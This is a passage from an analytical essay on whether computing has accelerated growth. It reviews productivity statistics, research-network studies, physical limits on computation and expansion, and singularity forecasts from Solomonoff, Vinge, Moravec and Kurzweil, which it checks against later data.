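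In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the same economists showed that such a delay also distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm's employees spend a tenth of their time for one year redesigning the business around new software. Sales fall by 10% while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output. Later the firm sells 10% more than it did at the start, with the same hours. Its measured productivity is now 22% above the low point, though the true gain is 10%. The statistics therefore understate progress while firms are investing and overstate it once the investment pays off. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would raise measured US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

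That correction is large for the level but small for the growth rate. If it had built up evenly over forty years, it would add less than 0.4 percentage points a year, whereas the gap between the first two rows of the table above is 2.2 points. The theory of delay is also hard to test, because anyone can explain a missing gain by saying that it hasn't arrived yet. Its proponents reply that electrification had two bursts of productivity growth with a slow period between them, so the slump after 2004 doesn't prove that the computer's contribution is over. But one earlier technology is weak evidence that computers will bring a second burst.

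Others suspect that the gains arrived but statisticians missed them, because people pay nothing for web search, maps or Wikipedia. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, tested this idea for the years after 2004. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 a person. Published estimates of the value of internet services fell far short of that. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used digital technology most.

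Later surveys produced much higher values. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, 2019) found that the median American would want about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Taken at face value, this is twice the missing output. But it measures what a service is worth to its users beyond its price, which official output has never included for any product. Antibiotics and running water would also score very highly. The statistics hide an acceleration only if this uncounted value has grown faster than it did in earlier periods, and these surveys don't go back far enough to test that.

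### Networks and research

Productivity figures cover the whole economy, but the feedback loop runs through research, where economists have been able to study the effect of networks more directly.

BITNET, an early network for email and files, linked its first two universities in 1981. Others joined at different times over the following decade. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008), in *Restructuring Research*, used these dates to compare how often pairs of universities published together before and after both had joined. In seven leading engineering journals, a connection raised collaboration by about 40% on average. Middle-ranked universities gained most, mainly by working more with top-ranked ones, and the effect was strongest for universities in the same area. Email seems to have added to in-person meetings more than it replaced them. But universities already planning to collaborate may have joined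 sooner, and a joint paper may take the place of two separate ones.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin, Stephan and Winkler, 2010) deals with the second doubt by tracking the individual output of 3,114 life scientists at 314 American institutions over 25 years. Scientists published more and found more new co-authors once their campus had BITNET. Women and scientists outside the elite universities benefited most.

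The best test of Bush's idea is an experiment with Wikipedia, because it made randomly chosen knowledge easier to find. Thompson and Hanley (2018), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, commissioned new articles on chemistry topics that the encyclopedia lacked. They published a random half, held back the rest, and compared the wording of both sets with later journal papers. Papers on the published topics moved closer to the Wikipedia text, by the equivalent of about one word in 300. Researchers with poor access to journals gained more than others.

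This is strong evidence that making knowledge easier to find changes what scientists write, but weaker evidence that it speeds up science, since scientists can borrow an encyclopedia's phrasing or references without discovering more. All three studies also measure one-time gains, such as those from a university joining a network or a topic getting its first good article. Such gains would have to keep coming to raise the growth rate permanently.

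Easier searching may also narrow the range of work researchers use. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, analysed a database of 34 million articles and the citations between them. As more back issues of journals went online, authors cited newer papers and a smaller range of them. Readers of printed volumes had come across things they weren't looking for, whereas online readers followed links towards what others already cited. Bush had hoped that trails would help researchers cross between specialities, but Evans's data suggest that many people on a shared network end up following the same few trails.

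### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

An analysis of citations suggests that research became less likely to take science and technology in new directions during the decades when computers spread. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reasoned that a disruptive discovery makes earlier work obsolete, so later authors cite it without citing the papers it built on.

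Their index scores each paper that cites the discovery or its references over the following five years. A paper scores +1 if it cites only the discovery, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores. If six papers cite only the discovery, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

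Between 1945 and 2010 the average for papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by 100% in the physical sciences. For patents it fell by between 79% and 92% from 1980 to 2010, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive works per year stayed about the same, while the total number of papers and patents rose enormously. By this measure, a much larger and better-equipped research community was making important breakthroughs at about the same rate as before. Park and his colleagues connected the decline with researchers drawing on a narrower range of earlier work, which Bush had also worried about in 1945.

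Much of the reported fall may come from errors in the databases. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that many entries listed no references. Such an entry scores the maximum of 1 if anyone cites it, because it has no listed references for later papers to cite. The researchers checked the original documents and found that most did have references, which the database had failed to record. These faulty entries were more common in older years, so they raised the early averages and created a decline as record-keeping improved. A simulation with random citations also reproduced the fall.

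Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after removing those entries. Both sides can be partly right, since a real decline may be much smaller than 92%. But cleaning the database doesn't fix another problem with the index. Authors now cite many more papers than they did in 1945, partly because software makes references easy to find and insert. A longer reference list is more likely to include both a discovery and its predecessors, which lowers the index even if discoveries are as original as ever. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli made this objection in *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation*. The large percentages are therefore poor evidence that science has slowed, and they don't support the idea that computers made breakthroughs more frequent.

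### Level or growth rate?

Computing has raised the level of human capability. Plotting that took Licklider hours now takes seconds, and the studies of BITNET and Wikipedia found effects on how researchers work. The evidence for a lasting rise in the growth rate is much weaker. American productivity grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster in the decade to 2004 than in the years that followed, which left output per hour roughly 15% higher than it would have been at the slower rate. The country kept that gain when growth slowed again. This pattern fits a technology that raises the level of productivity in a burst as firms adopt it.

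Nothing in the productivity record since 1948 looks like the steadily rising percentage rate that the bold claim requires.

Official statistics can't rule out a larger role for computers, however, because they record only the growth that happened. Growth had slowed in the 1970s, and it might have slowed further without computers, but nobody can observe that alternative. Comparisons between firms or countries are only a rough substitute, because new technology also spreads to those who didn't pay for it.

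The statistics are also a poor measure of capability in the wider sense. They value a calculation at its market price, which falls towards zero as chips improve. A chemist can now model a molecule in an afternoon, an ability that no amount of money could have bought in 1950. The national accounts record that ability mainly as the cost of a laptop until someone sells a product that depends on it.

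## 1961 to 2004: Physical limits on computing and expansion

Productivity statistics measure past growth in capability, but they don't show how much further it could grow. Between 1961 and 2004, physicists worked out limits that even perfect engineering could not overcome. These limits apply to the energy, speed and memory of computers, and to how much of the universe a civilisation could ever use.

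### The cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961) why a computer must give off heat when it erases information. He pictured one bit of memory as a particle that can rest in either of two hollows separated by a hump. The left hollow stands for 0 and the right for 1. Resetting the bit means getting the particle into the right-hand hollow wherever it started.

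If an engineer knows that the particle is on the left, a push will carry it over the hump, and braking it on the way down recovers all the energy of the push. If the particle is already on the right, the engineer does nothing. In principle, neither procedure uses up any energy, but a computer's circuits have to treat a bit the same way whatever its value. Landauer argued that no single frictionless push can handle both cases. Without friction, the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so the reversed push would have to send a particle resting on the right to the left in one case and leave it on the right in the other. The same starting point can't lead to two outcomes, so the reset needs friction, which produces heat.

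The minimum heat follows from counting states. Entropy, a measure of disorder, is k ln W, where W is the number of states a system might be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree. The bit has two possible states before the reset and one afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At an absolute temperature T, this takes at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits at that temperature.

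A colder computer would need less energy per bit, but on Earth a refrigerator would use up the energy saved, because it has to pump heat into warmer surroundings. Landauer did not guarantee that anyone could reach the minimum, and computers in 1961 used vastly more. In 2012 Bérut and colleagues published an experimental test, which *The ultimate physical limits to reversibility* (2016) cites. They moved a microscopic bead between two traps made of light, much like Landauer's two hollows, and the heat released approached kT ln 2 when they moved it slowly.

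### Computing without erasing

According to Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), von Neumann had guessed that every logical operation uses kT ln 2 of energy. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 doesn't show which of the other three pairs of inputs produced it. A computer can make AND reversible by keeping the inputs, but a long calculation would then fill the memory with intermediate results. Preparing enough blank memory would use about as much energy as the computer had saved, so Landauer concluded that a reversible machine would not be useful.

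His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way round this in 1973:

1. Run the calculation in reversible steps, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run all the original steps backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks.

Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, says that any computation without random steps can run reversibly if it keeps a copy of its input, with only the input and the answer left at the end. He adds that this need not take much more time or memory. Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, wrote that most of the plausible early conjectures about the limits of computing had turned out to be wrong, and he listed his own mistakes among them.

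Reversible computing removes the minimum energy loss per operation, but it is slow. In designs that can tolerate random thermal motion, the energy lost per step approaches zero only as the machine's speed does. If a machine runs at a hundredth of the speed and loses a hundredth of the energy per step, a hundred of them can do the original work in the same time with 1% of the energy. Idealised machines, such as a computer made of colliding billiard balls, could run at full speed without losing energy, but only in perfect isolation. Real computers also make errors, and each correction erases information, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy.

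Some philosophers of physics dispute this account. John Earman and John Norton argued that a device could reset its memory without producing entropy, but that measurement unavoidably produces it. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) takes a similar position. Bennett replies that Earman and Norton's device merges two paths through its program into one, which loses information just as erasure does. Neither side thinks a device can evade the second law. But if measuring a bit always produced entropy, copying one might too, and reversible computing would save less energy than Bennett expects.

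### The most that one kilogram can do

Even a computer that lost no energy would have a maximum speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the original. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in the 1990s that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A computer with that energy can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each one runs proportionally slower.

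Lloyd, an engineer at MIT, applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. A kilogram contains 9 × 10^16 joules, by Einstein's formula E = mc². If all that energy went into computing, the machine could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962, of 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram, but critics objected that his argument relied on a misreading of the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's result for a kilogram is within a factor of three of Bremermann's and has a sounder derivation.

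Physics also limits how much information an object can store. When an object falls into a black hole, its entropy disappears from view, so the second law of thermodynamics holds only if the black hole's entropy grows by at least as much. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein concluded from this in 1981 that an object of energy E and radius R can't have an entropy above 2πkER/ħc. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this limit to bits, giving about 1.6 × 10^42 for a one-kilogram sphere with a volume of one litre. Lloyd counted the states of hot radiation in that volume and estimated that a one-kilogram computer of that size could store only about 2 × 10^31 bits.

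The speed limit is a theorem of ordinary quantum mechanics, which physicists have tested extremely well. Lloyd notes that small quantum computers already flip bits as fast as the theorem allows for the energy they use. Bekenstein's bound is less secure because nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole.

Building Lloyd's machine would require turning its entire mass into energy and controlling the result, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if the machine made only one error in every ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's total power output. Lloyd also estimated that ordinary solid matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform at most about 10^40 operations per second.

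Exponential growth would reach even these limits surprisingly soon. The table assumes a machine that starts at 10^13 operations per second, about the speed of a laptop with a graphics chip, and doubles in speed every two years.

| Limit | Operations per second | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kilowatt at room temperature, erasing one bit per operation | 3.5 × 10^23 | 35 | 70 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10^40 | 90 | 180 |
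| Lloyd's kilogram | 5.4 × 10^50 | 125 | 250 |

Lloyd's final figure is 54 billion times the one for ordinary matter, but at this pace computers would reach it only about 70 years later. The starting point is also uncertain, because one arithmetic operation on a laptop involves many bits, but counting each arithmetic operation as a thousand elementary ones would shorten every time in the table by only 20 years.

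The first limit assumes that the computer erases bits, so reversible computing could exceed it. But a computer would have to be almost perfectly reversible to go much beyond it. A machine that performed 10^40 operations per second and erased a bit with each operation would need more than 160 times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Once a kilogram of matter reaches its limit, total computing power can keep doubling only by using more matter.

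### Kardashev's scale and the speed of light

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that classifies civilisations by how much power they use, to estimate what radio signals other civilisations might be able to send. If power use grew by 3% a year from the human level of his time, it would pass the higher levels of his scale within two thousand years.

| Type | Energy use | Watts | Years at 3% growth |
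|---|---|---|---|
| I | Humanity in the early 1960s | 4 × 10^12 | 0 |
| II | All the light of a star like the Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 1,090 |
| III | All the light of a galaxy | 4 × 10^37 | 1,950 |

Later writers usually put Type I higher, at about the amount of sunlight that reaches a planet. The scale is a poor measure of capability in general, because a civilisation that learned to do a million times more with each joule would stay at the same type. But it does show where exponential growth becomes impossible. At 3% annual growth, going from using the energy of one star to using that of a whole galaxy would take about 860 years. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so even at the speed of light, a civilisation could reach only a tiny fraction of its stars in that time.

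This holds for any physical resource. After t years, machines spreading in every direction at nearly the speed of light would have reached everything within about t light-years, a sphere whose volume grows as t³. If matter fills space roughly evenly, and each kilogram can do only a limited amount per second, then total capability can't keep growing faster than t³. Between year 1,000 and year 10,000 it could grow a thousandfold, whereas 3% annual growth would multiply it by more than 10^115.

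Cubic growth has an exponent p of two-thirds in the general growth equation. Capability still has no ceiling, but its annual growth rate is at most 3 divided by the number of years since expansion began, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. Growth within a galaxy would be slower still. The Milky Way is a thin disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars in reach grows only as the square of time.

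The argument assumes that nothing travels faster than light, which physicists have tested about as thoroughly as anything in physics. The argument applies to energy, matter and operations per second. Someone who measures capability by the value of ideas could reply that a better idea needn't use more matter, but then the claim of unlimited growth depends on the supply of ideas rather than on technology's physical power.

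### Dyson's endless thought

Growth that keeps slowing down might still never end. In *Time without end*, Freeman Dyson (1979) argued that life could think an infinite number of thoughts using a finite amount of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a creature is organised, not on what it is made of. A copy of the creature at half the temperature would then have the same thoughts at half the speed. Each thought would use half as much energy, so the copy would need a quarter of the power. Life could therefore keep reducing the energy each thought needed by cooling down as the universe cooled.

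One obstacle Dyson found was that a creature has to radiate away its waste heat. As it gets colder, the most heat it can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces, so below a certain temperature a creature that was always awake would overheat. His solution was for it to hibernate, thinking for short periods between long periods of cooling. In his worked example, a society as complex as present-day humanity could survive forever on 6 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in a few hours.

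This progress would be unlimited but very slow. The total number of thoughts in the example grows as the fourth root of time, so the universe has to become 16 times older for the total to double. Dyson also wanted memory to grow without limit. A digital memory can't hold more bits than its atoms allow, so he suggested storing information in continuous quantities, such as the angle between two stars, which people could measure ever more precisely as the stars moved apart. This memory's capacity would still grow only as the logarithm of time.

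In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy, called the cosmological constant. Krauss and Starkman (1999), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that such a universe has a lowest usable temperature. Distant galaxies recede faster than light, which creates a horizon around every observer, and theory predicts that this horizon gives off faint radiation at a fixed temperature of about 3 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. A creature can't cool below that temperature without using energy. Each thought therefore requires a fixed minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

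Dyson accepted that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013). He also argued that its core could survive if thinking used continuous quantities instead of digital ones. Whether the acceleration will continue is uncertain. In 2024 and 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a survey of galaxies, published results hinting that the energy of empty space may be weakening. Krauss and Starkman argued that thought must end in any expanding universe, because a hibernating society needs an alarm clock and every alarm clock eventually breaks. This argument is more speculative than their argument from temperature. They put the end of thought at least 10^50 years away.

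### Six hundred years of Moore's law

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the same two physicists, Krauss and Starkman, calculated how much computing an accelerating universe allows. They imagined machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, turning all the matter they meet into radiation and beaming it home. The horizon is about 14 billion light-years away. Energy from more than half that distance can never get back, so only an eighth of the volume within the horizon is usable. The expansion also stretches the returning light, which reduces its energy to an eighth on average. The total energy collected is about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. Dividing this by kT ln 2 at the lowest usable temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits for all future computing. This is close to the number of operations that Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated for the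 observable universe since the Big Bang.

Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. Going from one bit to their limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits takes 399 doublings, which is just under 600 years at 18 months per doubling.

Krauss and Starkman's total assumes that processing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, which reversible computing avoids. They took the figure from the theory of communication, but Landauer (1996), in *Minimal Energy Requirements in Communication*, had already argued that sending a bit requires no minimum energy either. Their earlier paper partly answers this objection. A civilisation with finite matter has finite memory, so it has to erase something whenever it observes anything new. Without erasing, it could only rearrange the same data until it began to repeat itself. This is a good argument that the number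 of different computations is finite, but it doesn't show that the number is as low as 10^120, because a memory of only 400 bits has more possible states than that.

Moore's law would have a limit even if computing consumed no energy, because the quantum speed limit still applies. If all 3.5 × 10^67 joules powered one computer, it could perform about 2 × 10^101 operations per second. A computer that started at 10^13 operations per second and doubled its speed every two years would reach that rate in about 590 years.

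The speed of light would stop the doubling earlier, since nobody could collect energy from billions of light-years away in that time. Suppose that machines left the Earth today at the speed of light and made every kilogram they reached compute at Lloyd's maximum rate. Matter in the Sun's neighbourhood averages about a tenth of the Sun's mass per cubic parsec (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). At that density, the doubling would have to stop after about 490 years, only 240 years after a single kilogram had reached its limit. The calculation uses only quantum mechanics, E = mc² and the speed of light, with optimistic assumptions about engineering, and does not depend on dark energy or the far future.

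## 1985 to 2005: Forecasts of a technological singularity

At the pace of Moore's law, computing is centuries away from its strictest physical limits. Between 1985 and 2005, several forecasters argued that this pace would increase once computers helped to design computers, and most of them predicted when the consequences would occur.

### Solomonoff's equations

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) turned Good's argument into equations. He started from the moment when machines can do as much research as all human computer scientists, whom he put at several thousand. In his model, the cost of computing halves every four years before then. Adding the machines doubles the research community, so the cost halves in two years instead.

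Let c be the size of the community and x the computing power that a dollar buys, both starting at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community.

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173c

In the first equation, money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster as the number of researchers grows. Together they make the growth rate of c depend on c², so the growth exponent approaches 2, as in von Foerster's population formula. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

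Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then and about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 makes R equal to 0.1, and the equations then reach infinity in about 2036. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations would fail before that date, but he still thought it very likely that the research community would expand a hundredfold within those 11 years.

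That hundredfold expansion looks less safe than Solomonoff thought, because it requires his equations to hold almost until the point where he expected them to fail. With R at 0.1, the community first doubles after 5.3 years, then again after another 2.8 years and again after another 1.4. It reaches ten times its original size 14 months before the date when the equations give an infinite value, and a hundred times only six weeks before. By then the cost of computing would have to halve every two weeks, but building a chip factory takes years.

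A simpler version is better known. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes it from a 1996 web article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each took 50% more work than the one before, all of them would still fit into eight years. If each took twice as much, every doubling would last two years and growth would be exponential. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, and later marked the article as obsolete.

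### How little feedback a singularity needs

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how strong the feedback between knowledge and computer speed must be to produce a singularity. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Under these assumptions, both knowledge and computer speed become infinite at a finite date. But he considered them too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete and a larger stock of knowledge takes longer to search.

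He then assumed a weaker link between knowledge and computing power. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge. The square grows far more slowly than an exponential, but knowledge still becomes infinite at a finite date. If total computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially over time.

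In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec considered growth between these two cases. He found that the equation dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) gives a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Starting from 1, x reaches 5.6 after one unit of time, about 600 after two and 190 million after three, but it remains finite at all times. Squaring the logarithm makes x become infinite in a finite time again.

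### Vinge's opaque wall

Moravec named his equations after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who was more interested in what kind of minds would come next than in growth rates. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
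- A large computer network and its users "wake up" as one superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge therefore expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the same range of dates in *The Technological Singularity*, a 2010 talk.

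Vinge thought the future beyond that point was unpredictable partly because change would be so fast. Humans can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and he expected a similar jump when machines took over the thinking. Developments that people had expected in a million years might arrive within a century. But he thought the quality of the new minds mattered more than their speed. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time would probably never reach a human insight. If the new minds were as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, human forecasters would lack the concepts they needed. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers, who try to imagine the future in detail, already felt "an opaque wall" across it.

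This is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios of what follows a singularity, but some things about that future can still be predicted. A beginner who can't predict a grandmaster's next move can still predict who will win the game. As far as anyone knows, thermodynamics and the speed of light would also limit superhuman minds.

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible, but he also described what would happen if it never came. If brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed, engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would enjoy a golden age that was also "an end of progress". Clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but transistor counts kept doubling, so hardware progress levelled off only in part.

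### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more confident that people could foresee what lies beyond the singularity, because he thought he had found the curve that technological progress follows towards it. He presented his law of accelerating returns in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and developed it in an essay and a second book. The essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), describes two feedback loops. People use each generation of technology to make the next, so progress grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, so the rate of exponential growth rises too.

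Kurzweil accepted that every particular technology follows an S-curve. Computing had already gone from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, with each new technology taking over as the old one approached its limits. Moore's law described only the fifth, integrated circuits. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

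Critics compared exponential trends to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on two resources that hardly run out: the tools that earlier technology provides and the variety of ideas that inventors and markets produce. His reply answers the objection that inventors will stop inventing, but it is weaker for computers, which also need energy, materials and money.

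To measure the trend, Kurzweil took 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century and plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation. He used a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth is a straight line. His line curved upwards. By his reckoning, speed for a given cost had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula to the data:

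calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.9 |
| 2075 | 10^40 | 0.5 |

The growth rate in this formula rises 3.4-fold each century. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, derives a curve of this kind in two steps. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to that power, growth is exponential. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, and new knowledge depends on power multiplied by spending, growth is double exponential.

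So all the extra acceleration comes from spending, and the derivation makes the growth rate proportional to spending. But spending on computing rose far more than 3.4-fold during the twentieth century. Kurzweil put it at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, whereas in 1900 the industry consisted of office calculators and census machines. By his own figures, each extra dollar must have bought much less progress than his equations imply. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit the history well even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

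Kurzweil expected growth in a finite world to stay finite. His Singularity is a period when growth becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and he expected people to keep up by merging with their machines. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose start and end people might dispute.

### Testing the computing curve

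The formula gives about 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2026. A laptop with a graphics chip performs about 10^13. Kurzweil's forecasts after 2000 assumed simple neural-network operations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Even allowing for that difference, the formula's result is about 100 times too high.

Growth has also slowed. Going from the formula's value for 2000 to 10^13 takes 12 doublings in 26 years, or about 2.2 years each. With the hundredfold allowance, it takes between 18 and 19 doublings of 1.4 years each. Under the formula, the doubling time was already 1.2 years in 2000 and should have kept shrinking. One reason for the slowdown is that Kurzweil's yearly doubling combined more transistors with faster ones, and clock speeds stopped rising at the old pace in the mid-2000s. The five technologies kept computing growing for a century,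 but that doesn't show that each new technology will grow faster than the last.

Even if the formula had stayed accurate until now, it couldn't hold for the rest of the century. In about 2043, the computing power it predicts would pass the limit for a one-kilowatt computer that erases a bit with each operation. If $1,000 bought a one-kilogram machine, the machine would reach the limit for ordinary matter in about 2075 and Lloyd's ultimate limit in about 2090. Kurzweil wrote that computers would not approach the physical limits in this century, but his formula implies that they would.

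### Counting milestones

Kurzweil also extended the law to all of evolution. The first steps of life took billions of years, the Cambrian explosion of animal forms took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* appeared within hundreds of thousands. Early tools took tens of thousands of years, but he thought that by 2001 a fundamental change took only a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A fixed ten-year doubling gives nearly 15,000, so exponential growth alone accounts for most of this figure. Nobody has defined a unit of progress with which to check the estimate.

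The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis drew the opposite conclusion from milestones of the same kind. In 2002 he combined lists from twelve sources with one of his own, and he notes that each date is generally the average of a cluster of events. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he fitted a logistic curve to the milestones and placed its steepest point around 1990. Since a logistic curve looks exponential before its midpoint, the older milestones fit both a logistic and an exponential curve. The choice between the two therefore depends on the most recent milestones, which are the hardest to judge.

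Modis later compared the two curves against twenty more years of history. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported that the exponential trend had implied major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none had appeared. The logistic trend put the next one around 2033. This counts against the exponential only if people can agree on what a milestone is. A supporter of Kurzweil might choose the smartphone or the rise of neural networks, and Modis has no neutral rule for excluding them. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis criticised Kurzweil for imprecise definitions, unchecked data and missing estimates of uncertainty. Modis's own forecast is open to the same criticism because it relies on milestones chosen by judgement.

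Another objection is that people remember recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian picks ten events from the last decade, ten from the ninety years before it and ten from the nine hundred years before that. The gaps between events will shrink towards the present even if the real pace of change was constant. Someone who did the same in 1900 would have found history speeding up towards 1900. Combining several historians' lists doesn't help if they all share this bias towards recent events.

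This objection mostly doesn't apply to Kurzweil's evidence from computers, because the speed and price of a machine don't depend on anyone's memory. Forgetting is also unlikely to explain the longest gaps, since hardly anyone believes that a billion years of single-celled life contained as many innovations as the twentieth century and left no trace of them. The bias matters most for the last few centuries, and a forecast for this century depends on that part of the record.

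Kurzweil's main answer to Modis was that S-curves succeed one another. Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, replied that growth slows between successive S-curves. He argued that a series of technologies can keep growing for a very long time without following a smooth exponential, so a forecaster who extends the exponential through a slow period will give dates that are too early.

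### The dated forecasts

The table grades Kurzweil's main forecasts from 2001 and 2005 as of October 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | 2010 | Two or three years late |
| Computers read and model texts on their own | 2010s | Roughly right; language models did this by about 2020 |
| Moore's law ends | By 2019 | Premature; transistor counts were still rising |
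| $1,000 buys the brain's computing power | 2023 | Missed by a factor of at least 20 |
| Tiny robots can scan the brain from inside | 2030 | Not yet due, and nothing close exists |

The hardware forecasts depend on a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil's 2005 appendix gives 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing the brain's functions and 10^19 for simulating every neuron in detail. He argued that errors of this size hardly matter, and under his formula a thousandfold error shifts the forecast by only about eight years. If computing power doubles every two years, the same error shifts it by twenty years.

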